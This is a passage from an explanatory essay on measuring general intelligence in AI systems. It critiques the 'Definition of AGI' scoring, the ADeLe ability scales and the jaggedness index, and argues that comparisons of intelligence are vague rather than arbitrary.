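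The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its average would have risen by 0.1 percentage points, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 39%. Regrouping the domains has a similar effect. McGrew's list of 16 abilities treats memory storage and retrieval as one ability. If the AGI test did the same, GPT-5 would score 4 out of 20 in the combined domain, and its geometric mean over the resulting nine domains would be 54%.

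Dividing a domain into smaller parts can lower its score if the parts are combined with a geometric mean. GPT-5 got 60% for auditory processing, but zero for rhythm and for judging music. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean within that domain would bring the domain's score close to zero. Under the same rule, a completely tone-deaf person would get zero for hearing and, if the domains were also combined this way, zero for intelligence.

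A strict rule makes more sense for a particular job. If a home assistant has to see, hear and remember instructions, being excellent at mathematics won't make up for being unable to remember. The employer can say which abilities the job requires and how good each one has to be. No similar list exists for intelligence in general, and the three people show that sight, hearing and memory storage would not all belong on it.

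### Whether general intelligence requires every ability

The claim that 100% means AGI could mean that any AI system with a full score has general intelligence, or that any AI system with general intelligence must get a full score. People with disabilities give us good reason to doubt only the second claim, because it would be strange to require sight of a machine but not of a person. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to rely on the second claim when they treat the difference between 57% and 100% as what remains before AGI.

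They could reply that AGI means AI with the full range of a well-educated adult's abilities, so a system could have general intelligence without being AGI. That use of the term is consistent, but a score of 57% would then measure how much of the human range GPT-5 covers. It wouldn't show whether GPT-5 has the kind of general intelligence that H.M. kept after his operation.

Chen and colleagues defend a less demanding standard, under which a system can have general intelligence without having every human ability. Their example of a missing physical ability is Hawking. H.M. and the children with developmental amnesia are examples for memory, and many of the other domains have similar examples. Blind and deaf people show that general intelligence requires neither sight nor hearing, and some people who reason well cannot read or have lost the ability to do simple sums.

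But even if no single ability is necessary, a system may not be able to do without all of them together. A student who fails any one of ten courses might still deserve a degree, but that doesn't mean a student who fails five would. GPT-5 scored 40% or less in five of the ten domains. The blind person in our example scored that low in only one, and scored 50% in another. When a person has low scores in many areas, psychologists usually stop describing a gap in one ability and consider a general intellectual disability. GPT-5 doesn't fit that description either, because it got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Its profile has no close human equivalent, so comparing it with a person who has one disability can mislead in either direction.

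Marcus, who wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, objects to relying on benchmark results. His objection would still hold if he agreed with Chen and colleagues that no single ability is essential, because today's models could lack general intelligence even if Chen and colleagues are right about what it requires.

Hawking grew up with a working body, and H.M. had 27 years of ordinary memory before he lost it, which weakens both examples. Beth, Jon and Kate are better examples because they lost most of their memory for events at birth or in childhood, but they went on learning facts at school. GPT-5 acquired its knowledge during training and, according to these tests, stored nothing new between sessions, so in that respect it is more like H.M. than the three children, with training in place of his schooling.

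### Notebooks, search tools and screen readers

Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when an AI system uses a strength in one area to cover up a weakness in another. For example, a system without long-term memory can reread a whole file of earlier work each time, as long as the file fits in its *context window*, the amount of material it can take in at once. A system that recalls facts unreliably can look them up with a search tool. The researchers argue that such methods give a false impression of general ability, so they turn off external tools for the memory tests.

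Allowing a blind student a screen reader in a comprehension test is consistent with denying an AI a search tool in a test of factual recall. The screen reader changes how the words reach the student, who still has to understand them, whereas the search tool supplies the answer. A psychologist testing a patient's memory would likewise not let the patient look in a notebook. An examiner would also be right to forbid the screen reader in a test of recognising printed letters, because it would recognise the letters for the student.

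The rule for the memory tests is therefore the same for people and machines. Elsewhere, Hendrycks and colleagues make allowances for a machine's lack of a body. An AI system can use a virtual mouse to show how fast it points and clicks, and virtual keys to write its answers. They also let GPT-5 use a mode that can work through a problem in writing before answering. This helps a model much as scrap paper helps a person, but they do not list it among the contortions. It is hard to say exactly why writing out the steps of an argument should count as part of the model's ability while keeping notes from yesterday should not.

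A test should give more credit for aids when it is meant to measure what someone can do at work or in everyday life. An amnesic person with a notebook could follow a procedure they learned last week, send a letter to the right address and look up a colleague's name. If the AGI test allowed the notebook, they could recover most of the 10 points for memory storage, and their total might be close to 99%. It would then be unfair to deny the same points to a model that saved notes in one session and read them in the next.

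It also matters who manages the notes. If a model decides what to write down and when to look at it, using the notes is partly its own achievement, as it would be for the person. If engineers choose the documents and give them to the model each time, the result reflects what the model and the engineers can do together. Similarly, an amnesic person who manages only when a relative keeps the notebook is less independent than one who keeps it alone.

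Hendrycks and colleagues object that using the context window as a replacement for memory takes a lot of computation, can overload the system's attention, and does not work for tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated information. Notebooks have limits too. Their owner has to remember to look in them and find the right page, and reading a nurse's name does not make her face familiar. But these limits are reasons to test how well an aid works rather than ignore it. It would be most informative to give each system two scores, one with its usual aids and one without.

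### Whether a gap affects other abilities

GPT-5's zero for memory storage might still be more serious than a blind person's zero for vision. A blind person can do most intellectual work without sight, while a model that keeps no new memories may have trouble with many different tasks.

GPT-5's scores give little sign of this. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing despite its lack of memory storage, but nearly all the tasks in those domains are short enough to finish in one session. The effect would be much larger in a job that takes weeks, because the model would have to learn the background again each session. Todd gives the example of *Pokémon*, a game that takes several days to play. Children can complete it, but the best models still could not when he wrote. Poor planning or poor vision could also have caused that failure, so it is unclear how much was due to memory.

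H.M.'s gap affected many tasks as well, from doing jigsaws to finding his way home. How serious a gap is therefore depends more on which ability is missing than on whether a person or a machine lacks it. Memory storage is especially important because it helps people find ways around their other weaknesses. Without it, Baggett would have had to reinvent his methods of division every day. This is a good reason to give memory storage more than 10% of the weight when judging whether a system can work independently for a long time.

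A gap in reasoning could affect even more tasks. GPT-5 got no points for *adaptation*, which the researchers measure with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the sorting rule changes, and only half the points for puzzles like Raven's. If the model is generally poor at detecting rule changes, it would have trouble with tasks that involve them in any subject. Its failure would then resemble the effects of damage to the frontal and parietal reasoning network more than blindness. But it might have failed for a narrower reason, such as difficulty reading the cards, and one test isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

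Researchers could find out how much a gap in one ability affects the others by closing the gap and retesting them. Fourati imagines a future model, labelled "GPT-6?", with the same scores as GPT-5 except that memory storage rises from 0% to 30%. The average would rise by only three points, while the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%. But this calculation assumes that the other nine scores stay the same, which is what researchers would need to test. If those scores rose when a real model gained better memory, that would mean poor memory had been limiting other abilities too.

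### Claims that AGI has arrived

People who claim that AGI already exists often use other definitions. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and advisory company Forrester, criticises Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, for not defining AGI when he said it had arrived. Forrester makes the same claim using a definition it published in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that can pursue goals on its own in different fields, learn new skills, and work with people and other machines.

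Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says that he helped to write *A Definition of AGI* but then turned to ten requirements he had set out in a bet, and that several of these look more like superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. But GPT-5 scored only 57% under the earlier definition, so Marcus could reject the claim that it was AGI without changing the requirements. The complaint would be fair if a system had already met them.

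The dispute about aids also applies to Forrester's definition. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 could not keep a new skill from one session to the next, so by that standard it did not learn new skills. But a model that can write down a procedure and follow its notes later might satisfy the definition. Two people could therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because only one of them counts its notes.

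Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, treat GPT-5's 57% score as a sign that AI is already about halfway to AGI, and expect most of the remaining progress to come from ordinary research and engineering. But some points may be much harder to earn than others. Ten points for memory storage might come from one good idea or take many years, so we can't predict how long the remaining 43 points will take from GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4.

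Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gives a 50% chance that an AI system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident. At that level, the choice between an average and a geometric mean would hardly matter. A system that scores 95% has lost only five points, so it must score at least 50% in every domain, and its geometric mean must be at least 93%. It could not have severe amnesia or be completely blind or deaf. The three people in our example scored 78%, 86% and 89%, so all of them would fall short of 95%.

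## Reporting a profile instead of a total: ADeLe and the jaggedness index

Totals of 78%, 86% and 89% do not show that one person cannot see, another cannot hear and a third cannot form new memories. All ten domain scores would show this, but an employer still couldn't tell from them which tasks each person could do. A zero for vision matters a great deal for sorting photographs but hardly at all for proving a theorem. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for linking a profile to particular tasks. The method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), places tasks and language models on the same scales.

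### Rating what a question demands

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs. Five are for knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The other two are for features that make a question harder without requiring any special ability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorised the answer. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten sums take no more skill at arithmetic than one, but a model with a 95% chance of getting each sum right would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

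Each question gets a level on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 for a very high one. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, a first degree and graduate study. To keep the other scales comparable, the researchers used a rule of thumb that about one person in ten can answer a level-2 question, one in a hundred a level-3 question, and so on. They did not test this rule on people.

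They also describe the levels as a ratio scale, on which a level-4 question demands twice as much as a level-2 question. The rule of thumb doesn't support this, because it doesn't determine where zero is.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using written guides with three examples for each level. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 ratings. Three of them rated each question separately, then met to discuss the large disagreements. The average agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs was 0.86, on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. GPT-4o can therefore follow the guides well. It is less clear that its ratings are correct, because the people who checked them worked on the study and some questions were beyond their expertise.

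### One question, from its ratings to a model's profile

One of the questions is a medical problem about a 58-year-old man. The supplementary information by Zhou and colleagues gives its ratings.

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 5 | Applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume |
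| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one does not know |
| 0 | Forming new concepts, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social sciences |

A model that gets this question wrong might reason well but know too little medicine. The researchers therefore use the question to estimate a model's level in applied sciences, where the question is rated highest, but not in logical reasoning. For each scale, they use only the questions that have no higher rating on any other scale. They calculate the percentage the model answers correctly at each level and fit a falling curve to the results. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it would answer half the questions correctly.

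Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for natural sciences and answered 62% of the questions on that scale correctly. If the researchers had included 500 copies of every level-5 question, the percentage would have fallen below 40%, but the ability would still have been 4.3. A model's ability also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers test, unlike a score from factor analysis.

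DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained to reason at length, has an ability of 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. The medical question demands only levels 3 and 2 in these abilities. If the model got it wrong, poor reasoning would be an unlikely explanation. A lack of medical knowledge would be more plausible, since the question demands level 5 knowledge and smaller models tend to know less.

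The same approach helps explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. This model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, while OlymMATH Hard questions often demand level 4 or 5. The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy. GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but much more scientific knowledge.

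Comparing a system's profile with a task's demands can also reveal a problem that averages would hide. In an example from the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because it has only level 2 on the second ability, where the task demands level 4, and its strength in the third ability does not make up for this. Yet the system's average is 2.25, which is higher than the task's average of 1.25.

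This rule is non-compensatory, but the task determines which abilities count. A score of zero for sight would not affect Morin's result on a task that doesn't require sight.

The rule can be too strict when a task can be done in more than one way. Someone who cannot see a friend's face clearly may recognise the friend's voice. Baggett divided numbers without the usual method, and autistic people may solve Raven's puzzles more visually than others do. ADeLe gives each question the same ratings whoever answers it, so if a model solves a spatial problem with algebra, the rating for spatial reasoning may be a poor guide to whether it will succeed.

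### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. For each model, they trained a program to predict which questions the model would answer correctly. The program used the 18 ratings for each question, the number for guessing, and the model's record of right and wrong answers. It did not use the model's 18 ability levels, so its accuracy is direct evidence that the ratings are useful but only indirect evidence for the ability profile.

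The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that a model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. The probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

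Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives a higher figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks. This appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which is for familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. A company's own work may be unlike any of the 20 benchmarks, so 0.75 is probably the most relevant figure for deciding whether to use a model. At that level the program is useful, but it would still put one pair of questions in four in the wrong order.

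A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks. On new tasks its AUROC fell to 0.79, and on new benchmarks it fell much further behind. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something common to different kinds of task.

It is weaker evidence for 18 separate abilities. When the researchers used only six of the 19 numbers, one of which was the number for guessing, AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 on average. Even atypicality, volume and guessing by themselves gave fairly good predictions, though none of them is an ability. The other scales may still be useful for explaining a failure, or for future models with different weaknesses.

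All 15 models predate the March 2025 preprint. The best already had abilities above 5 on some scales, which the researchers had to estimate by extending the curve beyond the available questions. Measuring today's strongest models would require many more questions at level 5 and above.

### Measuring how far a profile differs from people's

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could be very good at tasks people find hard while struggling with apparently basic ones. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the word "jagged" for this unevenness in 2023, when they studied how AI affected office workers' productivity. They found that how hard people find a task was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" in models that can do very impressive things but fail at simple ones.

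Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, first express a model's score on each task in human standard deviations:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They then clip the results at a limit, such as 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman score could determine the whole result. The *jaggedness index*, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

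J = √(((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N)

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the mean of the clipped scores. A model that is equally far above people on every task has an index of 0, and so does one that is equally far below them.

Their example uses a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, and ARC-AGI-1, the coloured-grid puzzles. People in the competition averaged 6.24 points out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 6.96 / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above their average. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below average. The mean of 1.99 and −1.02 is 0.49. Each is about 1.50 away from that mean, so the index is 1.50.

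| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro has a lower index because it improved much more on the puzzles than in mathematics. Morris and colleagues use the two tasks only to illustrate the method. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the results, and the tests limit the size of that gap. A model with full marks on both would have results of 2.50 and 1.57, so its index would be 0.47 even though it had shown no weakness on either test.

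Models can be jagged even if they have only one to three underlying abilities, as some factor studies suggest, although the ADeLe Team argues that these two claims are inconsistent. Suppose three models have results of 1, 2 and 3 in mathematics and −2, −1 and 0 in visual reasoning. The two sets of results correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet each model has a jaggedness index of 1.5, because the index compares the models with people, while factor analysis compares them with one another.

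### A person with one missing ability

Suppose a person is average on nine tasks and so far below average on a tenth that the result is clipped at −3. The mean is −0.3. Nine results are 0.3 above the mean and one is 2.7 below it, so

J = √((9 × 0.3² + 2.7²) / 10) = √0.81 = 0.9

That is almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, but the two figures are not comparable, because the index depends on which tasks the examiner chooses and how many. If the examiner had tested this person on only two tasks, the index would have been 1.5 if one of them tested the missing ability and 0 if neither did. With three tasks for the missing ability instead of one, and the same nine others, the index would have been 1.3. The index also depends on the limit. Morris and colleagues mention 2.3 as an alternative because it corresponds to the 99th percentile, and that limit would reduce the index for the original ten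 tasks to 0.69.

The index also doesn't distinguish a missing ability from an exceptional one. Someone who was average on nine tasks and 3 standard deviations above average on the tenth, as a person with a savant skill might be, would also get 0.9. This weakens one use Morris and colleagues suggest for the index. They expect very jagged systems to work alongside people more often than replace them, because people can do what the systems cannot. That is plausible for a system with a serious weakness, but less so for one that matches people on nine tasks and far exceeds them on the tenth.

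Morris and colleagues recognise that individual people are uneven too, so they compare models with the average of a group. But the average is smooth by definition, because its distance from itself is 0 on every task. Suppose half of a population is one standard deviation above average with words and one below with shapes, and the other half is the reverse. Every person then has an index of 1, even though the population average has an index of 0.

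Comparing a model's index with those of individual people who had taken the same tests would be more informative. If two tests correlated at 0.5 and the scores were normally distributed, about 7% of people would have an index of 0.91 or more, but only about 0.3% would have one of 1.50 or more. By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro's results would be unusually uneven for a person, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's extremely so. To find the real percentages, researchers would need to give both tests to the same people.

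### Choosing the abilities and the people

A profile can show weaknesses only in the abilities it lists. None of ADeLe's 18 scales measures lasting memory, so a model that scores zero for memory storage, as GPT-5 did, could still have an excellent profile. The first version also covers only tasks in text, which leaves out most of what a blind person would find difficult. Zhou and colleagues expect to add more scales, and acknowledge that every such list reflects the culture of the people who made it.

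Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list. Cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, make a short list, but high scores on them may not lead to good practical work. Practical skills are easier for users to understand, but the lists are long. One American list has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. The third kind is based on what people use AI for, which changes as the technology does.

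The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published another set of scales, its AI capability indicators, in June 2025. Experts assign each model's level, whereas ADeLe calculates it from the model's answers. The ADeLe Team considers its approach more robust but accepts that the OECD's is simpler and could be useful to policymakers. Experts can also judge abilities that have no good test. But if two experts disagree about a model, they may have no record of right and wrong answers to check.

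The ADeLe Team says the initial list of abilities matters little as long as researchers check how well it predicts results. That is partly right, since six numbers predicted almost as well as 19. But Zhou and colleagues also tried two other lists, and both predicted less well than their own. Accurate prediction is a good reason to prefer one list to another, but it can't show that a list is complete. For example, if no task in the test set depends on lasting memory, leaving memory off the list won't make the predictions worse.

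The jaggedness index depends just as much on the comparison group. In the Gemini example, Morris and colleagues compare the models with experts on mathematics but with ordinary people on visual reasoning. Most adults would score close to zero on AIME, so compared with them, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3, and its index would rise from 1.50 to about 2.01.

Even comparisons with two groups of ordinary people can give different results. The study that put people on the Epoch scale used an average of 77% for ARC-AGI, not 64.2%, perhaps because the puzzles were different. With that average and the same standard deviation, Gemini 3 Pro would be slightly below the average person in visual reasoning instead of about half a standard deviation above, and its jaggedness index would be 1.19.

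### Deciding between two profiles

Choosing between two models is easy if one matches or beats the other on every ability. Otherwise, the jaggedness index cannot settle the choice, because a lower index does not mean a better model. Morris and colleagues suggest judging progress towards AGI by a system's "floor", the general level it reaches across all its abilities, with its special strengths rising above it. If the floor is the lowest score, this is the same rule that gave Morin an intelligence of zero when sight was on the list.

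Predicting success on particular tasks is a better way to decide. For a single question, a company could rate the abilities required and send the question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or to a person if no model is likely to succeed. For a whole job, the company would need to combine the predictions for its different tasks. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of success on routine letters and a 40% chance on contracts, while another has 75% and 70%. The first model will complete more of the work only if letters make up more than two-thirds of it.

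The company can find that proportion by counting the letters and contracts it handled last year. It might also give contracts more weight if it decides that a mistake in a contract costs ten times as much as a mistake in a letter. There is no such record of tasks for deciding which of these models is more intelligent overall.

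## Whether every single ranking is arbitrary

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a person, animal or machine can do well in some and badly in others.
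3. No definitive list divides goals and environments into kinds, and no definitive set of weights fixes how much each kind matters.
4. So nobody can count the dimensions of intelligence, or weigh them against one another, without making arbitrary choices.
5. Where abilities correlate weakly, reducing them to one number also throws away a great deal of information.

The second step also applies to people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and that we cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. They also ask why apes should not be the standard for general intelligence, since apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling.

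Cases such as H.M. and the blind mathematicians support the second step well. The fifth step is true as stated, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans, which is hard to reconcile with the positive correlations psychologists have found since Spearman. A single number for a person loses a lot of information, but less than they suggest.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. No exact number of grains marks where a heap begins, but a million grains are a heap and two are not. Similarly, some sets of weights can be better than others even if no single set is correct. To support the move, Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on their claim that every scale of intelligence has an alternative that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

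That is true of some comparisons and false of others. Suppose a machine is three standard deviations above a typical person on nine abilities and one below on a tenth. A weighted average puts the machine ahead unless the tenth ability has more than three-quarters of the weight. Someone could defend such a weight for a particular job, but as a measure of general intelligence it would be much less plausible than most of the alternatives. (A rule that looks only at the lowest score would also put the person first, and whether that rule makes sense depends on what the comparison is for.)

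### Whether people have general intelligence

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, drew a stronger conclusion in his April 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. He noted, for example, that a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that people have general intelligence. One of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we think of ourselves as general because we don't notice the abilities we lack. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers play far better than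 he does, so they consider him good at chess only by human standards.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer could compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

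They are right that what a brain could do with unlimited resources is a poor guide to what people can do. But they also say that people can learn a wide range of tasks quickly, which is what most people mean when they call human intelligence general. The chess example relies on a ranking, with computers first, Carlsen second and the rest of us well behind, so it does not show that rankings are impossible.

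Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that no problem-solving method beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. For example, after a coin lands heads three times, one person might predict another head and a second person a tail. If both outcomes count equally, each person is right half the time, as is anyone who predicts in some other way.

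The theorem supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel up to a point, because it shows that a useful ranking has to give some problems more weight than others. But it also shows that some weightings are absurd. If every possible problem counted equally, a scientist would predict no better than someone guessing at random. People have good reason to give more weight to the problems that actually occur.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how fast a system learns new tasks, rather than its general intelligence. They include only tasks that have some utility, but leave open how to decide which tasks those are and how much each one matters. If one system learns languages quickly and manual skills slowly, while another does the reverse, we still have to weight the tasks to say which learns faster overall.

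### How often one system is ahead on everything

If one profile dominates another, we can rank it higher without choosing weights. Philosophers call this principle *Strong Pareto*. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend it against proposed counterexamples and argue that any systematic account of what makes one thing better than another has to begin with it.

The trouble is that dominance can be rare. Suppose two systems have *k* abilities that are unrelated to one another, and neither system is better on the whole. Ignoring ties, each ability is like a coin toss that decides which system is ahead. The first system wins all *k* tosses with a chance of (1/2)ᵏ, and so does the second, so

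chance that one dominates the other = 2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 2^(1 − k)

With two abilities this is 50%. With ten it is 1 in 512, or about 0.2%, and with the 18 scales of ADeLe it is less than 1 in 100,000.

Positive correlations between abilities make dominance much more likely. If ten abilities all depend partly on one general factor, the system with more of that factor has an advantage on all ten, so the comparisons tend to favor the same system. At a correlation of 1, all ten abilities would rank any two systems in the same order, and one system would always dominate.

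The table gives the chance of dominance when scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of abilities has the same correlation. IQ subtests typically have a correlation of 0.4, and the average among Zhu's twelve AI benchmarks was 0.79.

| Number of abilities | No correlation | Correlation of 0.4 | Correlation of 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| 5 | 6% | 27% | 57% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 12% | 45% |

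Two people chosen at random would therefore each score higher than the other on at least one of ten such tests about 88% of the time. For two AI models the figure would be about 55%. It would be lower for models released several years apart, since the newer one would probably have a large lead on most benchmarks.

These correlations come from comparing people with people, or models with models, so they do not apply to a comparison between a person and a machine. A model that is better than other models at science tends to be better at programming too, but a model that beats people at science may not beat them at programming.

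### Combining several rankings into one

When neither system dominates, we need a rule for combining their results. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some very reasonable requirements for such a rule cannot all hold together. He was interested in turning individual preferences into one order for the whole group, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply the theorem to words such as "healthy" and "intelligent" by treating the ranking on each dimension as one voter's preferences. The system that remembers best, for instance, comes first in the memory ranking.

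Suppose three AI systems, X, Y and Z, come in this order on three abilities:

| Ability | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | X | Y | Z |
| Reasoning | Y | Z | X |
| Vision | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on two of the three abilities, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. If a system ranks above another when it wins on most abilities, X ranks above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, so no system comes first.

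Averaging each system's places avoids this circle, but a change in one system can then reverse the order of two others. On memory and reasoning alone, X comes first and third, for an average of 2, while Y comes second and first, for an average of 1.5, so Y is ahead. If Z gets better at memory and worse at reasoning, the order can become X, Z, Y for memory and Y, X, Z for reasoning. X now averages 1.5 and Y averages 2, so X is ahead, although neither X nor Y has changed.

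Arrow showed that every other rule has some such fault. With at least three systems and a finite number of abilities, no rule can meet all these requirements:

- It uses only the order of the systems on each ability.
- It works for every possible combination of orders.
- It ranks all the systems, allowing ties but no circles.
- It ranks one system above another if it is ahead on every ability.
- It decides between two systems by looking only at those two.
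- It does not let one ability settle every comparison in which that ability favours one system.

One requirement D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider giving up is that the ranking be complete. One system would then rank above another only if it were at least as good in every ability and better in at least one. They object that this leaves far too many pairs unranked, and with ten unrelated abilities it would leave about 99.8% of them.

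Another option is to exclude unlikely combinations. They give the example of intelligence, where someone with extremely high verbal ability is unlikely to have extremely poor spatial reasoning. But they note that similar impossibility results hold under weaker versions of the requirement to cover every combination. Relaxing that requirement would also be a mistake here, because the unlikely combinations are the ones in dispute. Varley's patients could calculate without grammar, and AI models have profiles that no person has.

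D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer the escape that uses more information than the order alone. If each ability has an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, and we can compare a difference on one scale with a difference on another, a weighted sum meets all the other requirements.

Ranking things by adding their measurements requires comparable units. Suppose one object is 2 metres long and weighs 50 kilograms, and another is 1 metre long and weighs 51.5 kilograms. Adding the numbers gives 52 and 52.5, so the second object seems larger. In centimetres the totals are 250 and 151.5, so the first seems larger. Multiplying avoids the problem, because changing from metres to centimetres multiplies both products by 100 and leaves their order unchanged. D'Ambrosio and Hedden report that weighted products can therefore work without comparable units, but each scale then needs a true zero, as length and weight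 have, and no value can be negative.

Both solutions are harder to apply to abilities. Human standard deviations, which Morris and colleagues use, make the units comparable, but they depend on which people took the test. If a more varied group had twice the standard deviation in mathematics, the same lead in points would count for half as much. Multiplying scores, as Fourati's geometric mean does, requires a true zero, meaning a score that indicates no ability, but someone who solves none of the puzzles on a hard test may still be able to reason.

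Even with suitable scales, someone has to choose the weights. Infinitely many sets of weights meet the requirements, so D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that comparisons such as "healthier than" are probably vague. Suppose Bill has strong muscles and a mediocre heart, while Suzy has somewhat weaker muscles. She is less healthy than Bill if her heart is also worse than his, and healthier if it is much better. In some cases between these, no fact about how we use the word "healthy" settles which of them is healthier.

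"More intelligent" is better described as vague than as arbitrary, which is how Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe it. If it were arbitrary, every comparison could come out either way, but there are clear cases at both ends and unclear ones only in the middle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are still right about a good deal, because anyone who claims to rank the unclear cases exactly is presenting a choice of weights as a discovery.

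### When the abilities have different kinds of scale

Measures of AI use different kinds of scales. METR's time horizon is measured in minutes and has a true zero. On the Epoch index, only the gaps between scores can be meaningful, and the OECD's levels may give only an order.

Anna Khmelnitskaya proved a theorem about such mixtures, and *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) applies it to concepts with many dimensions. The theorem adds a requirement that tiny changes in the results should not have outsized effects. If the different kinds of scale cannot be compared with one another, it implies that the overall ranking must depend on only one group of dimensions, and the others cannot even break a tie. If we combined the time horizon, the Epoch index and the OECD levels in this way, two of the three would have no influence.

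Hedden and Nebel reply that one of the theorem's assumptions treats a change of units the same way as a real change in ability. A ranking should not depend on whether we measure time in hours or minutes, so the theorem requires the ranking to stay the same whenever all the numbers on a time scale become 60 times larger. But the numbers would also become 60 times larger if every system could really do tasks that are 60 times longer, and that might reasonably affect the ranking.

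Hedden and Nebel propose combining quantities, such as "two hours", instead of bare numbers. A rule could then treat an extra eight hours of time horizon as worth ten points on the Epoch index. The ranking would be the same if time were measured in minutes, since 480 minutes is the same length of time as eight hours. They say this approach also answers Arrow's theorem.

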